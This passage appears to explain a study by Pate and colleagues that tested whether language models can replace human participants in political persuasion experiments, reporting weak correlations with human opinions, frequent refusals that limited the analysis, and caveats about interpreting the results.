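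No model's opinions had a strong positive correlation with people's in any of the studies. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the study of the energy law, so it put about 76 per cent of pairs in the same order as people did. In a study of oil drilling and immigration, its correlation was −0.26, or about 37 per cent of pairs in the same order. The models' opinions also depended less than people's did on how strong they judged the arguments to be. Across conditions, the correlation between opinion and judged strength was 0.79 and 0.90 for people in the two studies that measured it, and between 0.19 and 0.77 for the models.

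Many models often declined to answer, and some did so more in certain conditions. Pate and colleagues left a model out of an analysis if more than 10 per cent of its answers were missing in any condition, so only three of the ten models remained in all four studies. Refusals are a difference in behaviour, but they also hide what the models would have answered. A developer may have trained a model to avoid political opinions, so its refusals may be little evidence of how it weighs arguments.

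The results are good evidence that these models can't stand in for people in such experiments. They are weaker evidence that the models reason differently from people, because an instruction to justify one's party affiliation can work only on someone who has one, and the models had none. Human averages are also noisy, so even a second group of people would not have reached a correlation of 1 with the first. The policies date from 2016 or earlier, so the models' training data may include how the debates turned out, which the original participants could not have known.

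Pate and colleagues tried asking models for reasons in all four studies, and giving them the demographic details of simulated respondents in one. Neither produced human-like results. But the study with demographic details was about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and mainly tested the effect of politicised scientific information. A more direct test would give the models a party affiliation in the study of the energy law, check that they answer in every condition, and see whether telling them to justify that affiliation moves them towards the party's position.
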